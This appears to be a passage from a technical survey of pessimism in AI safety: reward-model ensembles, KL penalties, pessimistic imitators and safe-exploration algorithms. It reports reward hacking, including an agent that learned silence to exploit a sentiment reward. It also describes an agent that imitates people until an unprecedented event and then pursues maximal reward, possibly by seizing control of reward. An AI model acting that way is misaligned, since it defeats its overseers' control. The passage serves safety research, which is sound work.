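These five reward models came from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data, which limited how much they could disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles of this kind with ensembles of separately pretrained networks, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. On ordinary test data, all the reward models for a task were about equally accurate. But when two separately pretrained models scored the same 16 answers, they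 ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

More diverse ensembles of reward models performed better. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-$n$ with a single large reward model beat the starting policy on 85.3 percent of prompts. Averaging the scores of an ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging across members with separate pretraining raised it to 90 percent. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the minimum score was worse overall, although the more conservative rules did slightly better with small reward models on this task.

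Even the diverse ensembles shared serious errors:

- When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to about 50 percent.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the researchers trained a policy for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

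In each case, the ensemble members agreed that the change was an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into those distant regions. The minimum over an ensemble is therefore the lowest of a few similar guesses, and a much lower score may also be consistent with the data.

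Ensembles also need more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. One way to reduce both is to give a single shared network several output layers. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found this design less effective against reward hacking than giving each member its own small set of adjustments to the network. That fits the finding that an ensemble protects less when its members have more in common.

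### Pessimistic selection among sampled answers

Best-of-$N$ sampling can fail even if the reward model is very accurate on average. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and one answer in 10,000 is worthless but receives a score of 1, while all other scores are correct and below 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-10 returns a worthless answer 0.1 percent of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so 63 percent of the time, because a larger sample is more likely to include one.

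Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replaced this rule with a pessimistic one. Their method penalizes a policy $\pi$ in proportion to

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is large when $\pi$ relies on answers that the base policy $\pi_0$ rarely gives. With a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}C^{\pi}$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\frac{\max\{0,\hat r(y)-b\}}{c},$$

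where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and the threshold $b$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than $1+1/c$ times as likely as before. With $c=0.05$, the limit is 21 times, so the worthless answer appears at most 0.21 percent of the time however many samples the computer draws.

The algorithm draws answers from the base policy and accepts or rejects them at random, so that the accepted answers approximately follow this formula. Huang and colleagues proved that its performance does not decline as $N$ grows, and that with a suitable penalty its loss is of the smallest order possible. Best-of-$N$ can match this if the designer chooses $N$ well and the base policy covers good answers very evenly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-$N$ first became more accurate and then less accurate as $N$ grew, with several base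 policies. The pessimistic method did not show this decline.

Pessimism cannot make up for poor coverage here either. There is a problem on which any algorithm loses at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error and $C$ limits how far the comparison policy departs from the base policy. For example, if the best answers make up 1 percent of the base policy's output, $C$ is 100, and an error of 0.01 can make a loss of at least 0.025 unavoidable.

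### A penalty for moving away from the base policy

A common safeguard during training is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

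$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\eta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. They interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, or a few tied answers, even if the reward were perfect. The penalty therefore also preserves the variety of the model's output.

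Its protection depends strongly on $\eta$. Suppose again that one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, and all others score 0. The trained policy gives the worthless answer 1.5 percent of the time with $\eta=0.2$ and 69 percent of the time with $\eta=0.1$.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not distinguish improvements from changes that exploit errors. This may explain why Coste and colleagues got better results by combining the penalty with a pessimistic ensemble.

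In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote that all leading language models at the time were agents trained with a KL penalty of this kind. It is less clear whether developers kept the penalty for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. They have less reason to use it when a program checks the answers, because a reward based on those checks usually has fewer errors to exploit than a learned one.

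### What a new situation does to the penalty

The base policy is usually a network trained to predict what people write, so it is only an imitation of the people the designer trusts. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to an imitation is a much weaker constraint than staying close to the people themselves.

Suppose a trusted policy never presses a certain button. A finite record of its behavior cannot rule out a small chance that it would, so an imitator learned from that record presses the button with probability 0.005 at each step. The KL divergence of the trusted policy from the imitator is only 0.005 nats per step, which makes it a good imitator by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, and so satisfies any limit on KL divergence from the imitator. But the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes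 does something the trusted policy never does. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 99.3 percent chance of pressing the button at least once.

An agent that benefits from the button being pressed can press it with certainty instead of waiting for chance. This causes a one-time increase of $\ln(1/0.005)$, or 5.3 nats, in its KL divergence from the trusted policy.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to whole plans. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable model of the trusted people, with the same preference for short programs as AIXI. Let $E$ be an unprecedented event. The proof uses twin models again:

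1. For each model of the trusted people, construct a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The twin's program is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits. These bits describe $E$, the reward function, the search for a good policy and how close to the maximum that policy must come.
3. As before, the data up to $E$ cannot separate a model from its twin, so the twins keep at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief.
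4. Once $E$ happens, the imitator gives every course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. That policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most $\Delta$ bits in total, from then on.

In Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, the twins restrain the agent because they predict disaster after $E$. Here the twins are models of people who begin to pursue reward after $E$, so they allow the agent to do the same. If $\Delta$ is 30 bits, a total budget of 21 nats is enough for the agent to pursue reward for the rest of its life. Spread over a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), this is only 0.00002 nats per token.

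The agent can imitate people with no KL divergence until a simple unprecedented event happens, then use the entire KL limit to switch away from imitation. There is always another such event, because reaching a step with a round number is one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. More training data therefore raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly.

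The result matters for safety if a nearly maximal reward is a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, since a capable agent might get one by taking control of how people assign reward. The theorem shows that a KL limit above $\Delta$ permits a policy that earns nearly maximal reward, but it does not show that training would find one. A tighter limit might still exclude such a policy, but it would also keep the agent closer to the imitator in everything else.

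Other measures of distance, such as total variation distance, can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance limits the total probability that the agent may shift between courses of action. Under a limit of 0.1, the agent can move 10 percent of its probability to the plan with the highest reward, even if the base policy perfectly copies the trusted people and would never follow that plan. A finite limit on KL divergence from that base policy would rule the plan out.

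Real imitators can also be too confident in new situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose base policies predict an average action and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Away from the demonstrations, the neural networks predicted poorly, yet their predicted $\sigma_0$ fell towards zero. The KL penalty contains the squared difference between the agent's average action and the imitator's, divided by $2\sigma_0^2$. For a difference of 0.1, this term is 0.5 when $\sigma_0$ is 0.1, but 5,000 when $\sigma_0$ is 0.001. The penalty then pulled the agent towards bad actions and made learning slow and unstable. A different kind of imitator, whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations, solved this problem. However, Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that an imitator that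 is properly uncertain in new situations also gives a reward-seeking agent more freedom there.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the Mixtral base model wrote the student's. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

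The base policy was also Mixtral, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The researchers built this limit into the agent's network because they could not find a suitable fixed penalty per token. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, while a strong one kept it from learning at all.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply earned a neutral rating of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used few additional nats. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies. With 10 nats, it did not have enough for that switch and stayed silent only some of the time.

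A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a pattern that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral's predictions.

In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model over the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, the average KL divergence per token fell by half. The 10-nat agent was still silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, so a low average does not rule out a lasting change in behavior.

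The experiment supports the claim that a small KL divergence is enough for an optimizer to push an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show, but it did not test an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also note that the simplicity of silence does not come from its high reward, so the experiment does not confirm the theorem's link between simplicity and high reward. The evidence comes from three runs at each KL budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent had learned little.

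### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda introduced in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose it has three plausible models:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
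| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

The pessimistic imitator's action probabilities add up to 0.8, and it asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the models equally would take C with probability 0.033, and an optimizer could make C certain with a KL divergence of 3.4 nats from that imitator. Any policy that might take C has an infinite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator, because the pessimistic imitator gives C zero probability.

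To form the set, the imitator ranks its models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Let $w(\mu)$ be the prior weight of the true model $\mu$ of the trusted person. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\mu)$, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would. It follows that

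$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator})\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{trusted person}).$$

Any agent that stays within the budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the trusted person. This guarantee holds even after an unprecedented event, and an ordinary imitator does not provide it.

As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the required degree of pessimism depends on the prior weight of the truth. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00001. With such a large set of models, few actions may be possible under all of them, in which case the agent must also be allowed to stop and ask. The requests become rarer with time. The sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking is finite, so that probability can exceed 10 percent on only finitely many steps. This result applies to the imitator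 itself, which does not seek out unfamiliar situations as an optimizer might.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. An ensemble could approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important alternatives. The errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in ensembles of reward models are a concrete reason to hesitate.

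### Training an adversary to find the worst plausible world

The learned adversary in *Safety cases for Pessimism* also approximates the worst case. It searches for a low-reward world-model that still fits the data, whereas an ensemble relies on random differences between its members to expose an error.

In principle, this could catch errors that a whole ensemble shares. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a model in which people dislike the constant use of lists might fit the comparisons nearly as well as one in which they like it. Five reward models may all miss that possibility, but an adversary would have an incentive to find it.

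The post applies the same idea to questions about what an AI system knows. Suppose a system guards a diamond, and people train a second network, the reporter, to report whether the diamond is still there. One reporter might state what the system knows, while another might predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the right answers in training if the human labels are correct, but they disagree after a theft that the video does not show. A pessimist keeps many reporters that fit the training data and raises the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing. This works only if at least one of them reports what the system knows.

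If an adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action, the agent cannot act. The post suggests adding data showing that some actions are safe, or being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying. It describes doing too little as a graceful way for an agent to fail.

This argument is untested, and it depends on how much extra prediction error the designer allows the adversary. A small allowance may exclude the model that matters, while a large one may let the adversary predict disaster whatever the agent does. The post gives no method for choosing an allowance that avoids both problems.

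## What pessimism costs in capability, and what limited optimism recovers

When every option looks dangerous to Cohen and Hutter's agent or Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, a mentor acts instead, so caution does not paralyse either agent. Caution still makes both agents less capable. They have to wait before they can act alone, they never try some novel actions that would have turned out well, and they may have to avoid results better than any mentor's because such results are unprecedented.

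### How long the mentor stays in charge

Suppose the twin model that predicts no reward after some event starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. To keep the chance that the agent causes the event first below 1 percent, the designer of Cohen and Hutter's agent needs

$$1-\beta \le 0.01\times 2^{-20}\approx 10^{-8}.$$

The agent then has to plan for all its world-models except those that make up the last hundred-millionth of its beliefs.

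Raising $\beta$ slows ordinary learning only modestly. Suppose a familiar lever gives a reward 60 percent of the time, and a false model with the same starting weight as the true one predicts a reward 50 percent of the time. An agent with $\beta=0.95$ drops the false model after about 150 pulls, and an agent with $1-\beta=10^{-8}$ drops it after about 915. The second agent's threshold is five million times as strict, but the agent needs only about six times as many pulls, because each observation multiplies the odds between the two models.

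The real agent has far more than two models, and no theorem limits how long its mentor stays in charge. Golden Handcuffs does have a limit. With $L=999$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ for the true environment, the expected number of steps on which its safety trigger holds is at most

$$\frac{999}{0.01}\times 100\ln 2\approx 6.9\text{ million}.$$

At one decision per second, that is 80 days. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the $L$ sufficient for safety, and so roughly doubles the limit. Ten extra bits raise it to more than 220 years. The environment's complexity matters much less, since its description must grow by 100 bits to double the limit.

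The scheduled rollouts are in addition to this. With the same discount factor, they take up less than half of the agent's steps only after about 22 million steps.

The figures for $\beta$ and the safety trigger are guarantees, not predictions. The limit of 6.9 million applies to the expected count, and the actual count could be much lower. Setting $1-\beta$ to $10^{-8}$ is enough for the stated protection, but a less pessimistic agent might also avoid the event.

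With the $L$ of 1.1 billion from the earlier Golden Handcuffs example, the theorems would require mentors to choose roughly the first 6,500 actions and would allow up to 7.4 trillion steps of safety deferrals in this environment. The true number could lie anywhere between the two, and nobody has run the agent to find out.

### Good surprises that the agent never tries

Waiting does not help with an action that nobody tries. The safety proof also applies equally to good and bad events. Suppose the first use of a new vaccine and the first release of a new virus each take 20 bits to describe. A $\beta$ high enough to guarantee that the agent avoids being the first to release the virus also guarantees that it avoids being the first to use the vaccine.

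The two-lever machine, where B gives 0.3 more than A unless B is a trap, gives an idea of how much capability pessimism sacrifices. The table shows how unlikely the trap must be before each agent will pull B without help.

| Agent | Pulls B if the probability of a trap is below |
|---|---|
| Greedy Bayesian | 1 in 3 |
| Cohen and Hutter's, $\beta=0.95$ | 1 in 20 |
| Golden Handcuffs, $L=999$ | 1 in 3,300 |
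| Cohen and Hutter's, $1-\beta=10^{-8}$ | 1 in 100 million |
| Golden Handcuffs, $L\approx1.1$ billion | 1 in 3.6 billion |

Suppose the probability of a trap is one in a million. The agents in the last two rows refuse B and give up 0.3 on almost every future step, a total of about 30 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the worst outcome is a broken machine, refusing is a poor decision, since the expected loss from the trap is only 0.00006. But if the trap stands for a disaster more than 30 million times as bad as losing one unit of reward, the agents are right to refuse. Ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 cannot represent this difference.

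If a mentor pulls B and gets 0.9, the restriction no longer applies. The lasting loss of capability therefore comes from good actions that the mentor would never think of or would not dare to take.

### Success as an unprecedented event

An agent that outperforms its mentor by a wide margin does something that has never happened before. In Cohen and Hutter's coin-flip example, the mentor flips a coin to choose each action, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2. Let $E$ be the event that more than 600 of the last 1,000 actions were heads. The mentor alone has about a one in ten billion chance of producing $E$ in any given 1,000 flips.

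$E$ is easy to describe and to check, so the safety theorem covers it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent is almost certain not to cause $E$ before the mentor does, and it cannot average more than 0.80 over 1,000 steps, compared with 1.00 for the best policy, until one of the mentor's actions takes the count above 600. The same restriction then applies at 700 heads, and later at 800.

Here the restriction is mild, because the mentor chooses heads half the time and can set a precedent whenever the agent asks at the right moment. It is much more serious when the better result depends on an action that the mentor would never choose. A designer who wants discoveries from the agent would then need a $\beta$ high enough to exclude disasters but low enough to allow discoveries. The theorem gives no reason to expect that such a value exists, because the protection depends on how complex an event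 is to describe.

### Can a safe pessimist be useful?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem when he reviewed Cohen and Hutter's agent. If designers set $\beta$ high enough to be confident that the agent is safe, it may always defer to its mentor, which would make it useless. Shah credited this point to Cohen. He compared pessimism to impact measures, which penalize an agent for having large effects on the world. In both cases, he doubted that a method with no knowledge of human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. He still thought designs with some of these properties were valuable.

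Shah's objection, taken literally, conflicts with the theorem that the agent asks its mentor less and less often. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so the agent could still defer to its mentor for longer than anyone would want to run it. In practice, the objection holds unless something else makes the agent useful sooner.

Three arguments in Cohen's writing are relevant here, although he does not present them as answers to Shah. First, Cohen and Hutter suggest that a 99 percent pessimistic agent could still exploit the many patterns people overlook.

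The safety calculation required a $\beta$ far above 99 percent, but this matters less when evidence is plentiful. Starting from even odds, reaching odds of 100 million to one takes about four times as many independent observations as reaching 100 to one. A pattern in medical records that became 99 percent certain after 1,000 patients would reach odds of 100 million to one after about 4,000. This reasoning applies to patterns that ordinary data keep confirming, but not to those that only a new kind of action could confirm, which may include many of the most valuable discoveries.

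Cohen and Hutter also argue that because an agent with almost no pessimism should far outperform people at most tasks, a more pessimistic one should still modestly outperform them, provided performance does not drop suddenly as pessimism increases. On the two-lever machine, it does drop suddenly. If the trap has a weight of 0.3 but the good world is the true one, the agent earns 0.9 per step for any $\beta$ below 0.7. Above 0.7, it earns 0.6 per step until a mentor tries B.

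Cohen's second argument is that designers can confine pessimism to chosen questions. *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests that an agent given examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying now and act on ordinary expected values otherwise. It would not have to assume the worst about unrelated questions, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

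This method could recover a lot of capability, but it loses much of the safety theorem's appeal. The theorem covers events that the designers never thought of, whereas this method requires them to name the question and collect examples. A broad question such as "Is this a lie?" might still cover many disasters that nobody listed, because an agent may need to deceive people to cause them. The method recovers no capability when the same question applies to both the danger and the opportunity. For example, an agent that is pessimistic only about breaking the machine still refuses to pull lever B.

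The post also proposes making misleading models more complex, so that the agent can be safe with less pessimism and lose less capability. The ferry hypothesis might then be too complex for the adversary to use. But a model of a real, unfamiliar danger may be just as complex, in which case the same level of pessimism would exclude both.

The third argument is that an agent hampered too much by pessimism fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. This is true of an advisor that declines to answer, but less so of a system that must keep acting, such as a car on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous and a mentor may not respond in time. A timid agent also gives its developers a reason to reduce its pessimism. As they do, they can see the agent become useful without being able to tell when it stops being safe against events that have not happened yet.

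### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

In all three arguments, the agent cannot tell a good surprise from a bad one by its uncertainty alone, so designs that mix the two rules need additional information. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate measure of harm. Its algorithm, SOOPER, gives the agent a reward to maximize and a cost to limit, such as one for hitting an obstacle. In every training episode, the expected discounted cost must stay within a budget $d$.

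The agent starts with a policy that is safe but not very good, which comes from a simulator or from recorded data. It also learns a model of the environment that includes an estimate $\sigma$ of the model's own error. Before each action, the agent checks whether

$$\text{cost so far}+\gamma^{t}\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

$\hat Q_c$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and following the safe policy afterwards, plus a penalty proportional to $\sigma$ at every step. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over.

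Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. It considers a shortcut with a predicted further cost of 2, counted from the start of the episode, and an uncertainty penalty of 3. The total is 11, so the safe policy takes over. When later data reduce the penalty to 1, the total falls to 9 and the agent may take the shortcut, which the safe policy might never have done. The agent can then use the part of the budget that the safe policy would have left unused.

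The agent is optimistic when it plans. It practises in its learned model and receives a bonus there that is also proportional to $\sigma$, so uncertainty counts in favor of an action during planning, even though it counts against the action in the safety check. If an action would trigger the safe policy, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives the lowest plausible reward that the safe policy could still earn from that point. The agent therefore has an incentive to find better routes that pass the safety check.

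The bonus also enlarges the set of policies that the agent can prove safe. An agent that only looks for the best policy within the current set may never collect the data it needs to prove that a better one just outside the set is safe. Earlier methods usually dealt with this by first exploring without regard to reward, so they could perform arbitrarily badly during that phase. SOOPER pursues reward while it enlarges the set.

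Wendl and colleagues proved that with high probability the agent stays within its cost budget in every episode. Their bound on total regret over $N$ episodes is of the order of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could learn about the environment from the data. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly, the average regret per episode goes to zero. If it grew as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound would grow in proportion to $N$ and would guarantee nothing.

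The safety proof requires a large penalty. Its formula multiplies $\sigma$ by about 5,900 when the discount factor is 0.99, there are four state variables, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the confidence multiplier is 2, and both the costs and the model's scale constant are at most 1. Even a model error of 0.001 then adds almost 6 to the predicted cost of each step. The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks to estimate $\sigma$, and the proof does not show that such an estimate is reliable.

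Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, another algorithm for safe exploration, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard methods for learning under constraints. All four started from the same safe policy and were tested on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the policy had trained on. SOOPER satisfied the safety constraint throughout learning, and it earned about as much reward as any other method that satisfied the constraint, or more.

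In another test, MOPO produced the initial policy from two million recorded steps of a simulated robot navigating to a goal. SOOPER outperformed the other methods while staying within the limit. Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER directly on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires while making 60 decisions per second. Over five training runs, it earned roughly twice as much reward as the initial policy and satisfied the safety constraint throughout. The researchers report that their ablations, which test parts of the algorithm separately, showed that every component was important for combining performance with safety.

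SOOPER can distinguish opportunity from danger because the designer has defined danger as a measurable cost. The proof also assumes that the initial policy is safe and that the true dynamics always lie within the learned model's margin of error. These assumptions fit a car that must avoid tires much better than an agent that must avoid disasters nobody has described. The constraint limits average cost, so an agent may satisfy it and still have a rare, severe accident. Each episode ends with a reset, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

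### Giving rare failures more weight

A measured cost can also make the learning process itself more cautious. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, changed the way an agent updates its policy. An ordinary update calculates which small change to the policy would improve its score, where the score is reward minus a multiple of the cost. SHAPO takes these steps instead:

1. It finds the small change that would make the current policy's estimated score worst, within a fixed limit on KL divergence.
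2. It calculates the direction of improvement from that worse policy.
3. It applies the improvement to the original policy.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and takes the unsafe one 1 percent of the time under its current policy and 2 percent of the time under the worse policy. The pressure to avoid the unsafe action then almost doubles. If a rare good action instead falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent under the worse policy, the pressure to take it more often is halved. SHAPO therefore learns faster from rare failures and more slowly from rare successes. The slower learning from successes is a small-scale version of the opportunity cost on the two-lever machine.

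Mani and colleagues interpret the worse policy as a pessimistic estimate of how good the current one is. They model uncertainty about the policy's parameters as a normal distribution that narrows as the number of independent samples, $n$, increases. In that model, a limit of

$$\delta=\frac{z^2}{2n}$$

corresponds to a score $z$ standard deviations below the estimate. If the designer keeps $\delta$ fixed, the degree of pessimism rises with experience. A limit that corresponds to the 5th percentile after 100 samples corresponds to about the 0.05th percentile after 400. A confidence interval would have halved in width over the same period, so an agent that wanted to stay at the 5th percentile would have to cut $\delta$ to a quarter. In practice, $n$ is hard to determine because successive samples in reinforcement learning are not independent.

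Mani and colleagues report that adding SHAPO to existing methods consistently improved the balance between safety and performance on simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gym and MuJoCo. It reduced total failures during training and made episodes with extreme costs less common. Changing the policy update mattered more for safe exploration than making the same change to the network that estimates values.

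Like SOOPER, SHAPO needs a cost signal, but it has no safe policy to fall back on. The agent starts with random behavior and learns which actions are unsafe partly by taking them. The method is therefore useful when failures in training are tolerable and the aim is to reduce their number, but not when even one failure would do irreversible harm.

### Exploring where uncertainty is moderate

A designer who has no measure of harm might use the amount of uncertainty as a sign of danger. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, assume that an agent can safely explore somewhat unfamiliar states but should avoid very unfamiliar ones. They compare this to a new driver who tests how a car handles without driving at its limits.

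Developers train the policy entirely offline and freeze it before deployment. Because it does not change while it operates, they can test it beforehand. While doing its main task, the policy also gathers data near the edge of the familiar region, which developers can use in the next round of training.

A simple bonus for being at the edge does not work well, since the agent can reach the best-paid spot and stay there. Roknilamouki and colleagues reward movement instead. Let $U(s)$ be the uncertainty in state $s$, $U^*$ the level that the designer wants the agent to explore, and $\Delta$ the agent's step. The extra reward is

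$$\tanh(U^*-U)\,\nabla U\cdot\Delta+\bigl(1-|\tanh(U-U^*)|\bigr)\,(W\nabla U)\cdot\Delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla U$ points towards greater uncertainty, and the matrix $W$ rotates it to point along the edge. The first term draws the agent to the chosen level from either side, and the second rewards it for continuing to move once it gets there.

Suppose uncertainty rises by 1 per meter and $U^*$ is 0.5. Where $U$ is 0.1, a 0.1-meter step towards the edge earns about 0.038. At the edge, a 0.1-meter step along it earns 0.1, while standing still earns nothing. If the agent has gone too far, to where $U$ is 0.9, another step inwards loses 0.038.

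This is only a weak deterrent. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that the first term roughly cancels out in the long run, because when the agent leaves the region it regains what it lost on entering. That leaves only the difference in reward for moving parallel to the edge. In the example, a step in that direction gets 0.062 where $U$ is 0.9, compared with 0.1 at the edge. If the main task gave 0.04 more reward per step inside the dangerous region, the agent would get more reward by staying there. Testing in a simulator may not reveal the consequences, since the region is dangerous because the simulator is unreliable there.

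The experiment was a two-dimensional navigation task with one unreliable region. A pessimistic agent detoured around it. The agent with the new reward approached the region, moved along its boundary and then continued to the goal without going deep inside. Roknilamouki and colleagues specified the uncertainty estimate $U$ by hand, so the test shows how the reward affects behavior when that estimate is correct. A learned estimate would need separate checks to ensure that it never understates the gap between the simulator and reality.

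Even with a perfect estimate of uncertainty, the designer must know the level at which mistakes become permanent and set $U^*$ below it. On the two-lever machine, lever B is only one pull away from familiar behavior, and that pull may break the machine.

### Choosing the degree of pessimism after deployment

The right amount of pessimism may also depend on how much the world has changed since the data were collected. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained with different degrees of pessimism on the same recorded data, then trained further online. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as the recorded one, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the dynamics and rewards. The pattern held in four other controlled settings.

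With a fixed uncertainty penalty like MOPO's, the designer has to choose one degree of caution in advance. Training several policies with penalties of different strengths can still miss some compromises between reward and certainty. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1) for predicted reward and certainty. If the weights on the two goals add up to one, the middle policy always scores 0.45 and the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects the middle policy.

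The paper's method, HiP3, treats reward and certainty as separate goals and trains policies for different ratios between them. The certainty score is $e^{-u/1.5}$, where $u$ is the estimated model error, so it falls from 1 to 0.37 as $u$ rises from 0 to 1.5. After deployment, a bandit algorithm picks a policy at each step based on the current state. The bandit sets the agent's level of pessimism with an optimistic rule, which adds a bonus to policies it has rarely tried in similar states, much as UCB1 does for arms. On the D4RL robot tasks, HiP3 had the best average performance among the methods tested, and its advantage was clearer on changed tasks than on unchanged ones.

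HiP3 learns from the rewards which policy suits the situation, so it does not need to recognize danger in advance. This assumes that the agent can recover from trying the wrong policy. A simulated robot can start again after a fall, but on the two-lever machine the bandit could learn that the optimistic policy was a mistake only by breaking the machine.

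## Whether pessimism keeps working as agents grow more capable

An agent can become more or less cautious even if its designer never changes $\beta$ or $L$. As it grows more capable, it may gather more data, consider more hypotheses, search harder for plans, or write programs that act on its behalf. More data mostly helps pessimism, but pessimism may not constrain those programs at all.

### More data

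Suppose an agent with $\beta=0.95$ considers three models of the two-lever machine. All three predict a reward of 0.9 for the first pull of lever B, but one predicts no reward after that.

| World-model | How often lever A pays | After a pull of lever B | Weight at first | Weight after 500 pulls of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 60 percent | Nothing changes | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Its twin | 60 percent | No reward ever again | 0.01 | 0.10 |
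| False model | 50 percent | Nothing changes | 0.90 | Below 0.001 |

At first, the false model and the true model have a combined weight of 0.99, so the agent leaves out the twin and pulls B. If a mentor first makes it pull A 500 times, and 60 percent of those pulls pay, the false model loses almost all its weight. The true model then has a weight of only 0.90, so the agent must keep the twin too. Learning about A has therefore made it more cautious about B, which it now refuses to pull.

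Until someone pulls B, the twin's weight stays in a fixed ratio to the true model's, as in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. The agent is least protected early on, when false models may leave little weight for either. This is another reason to let a mentor act alone at the start.

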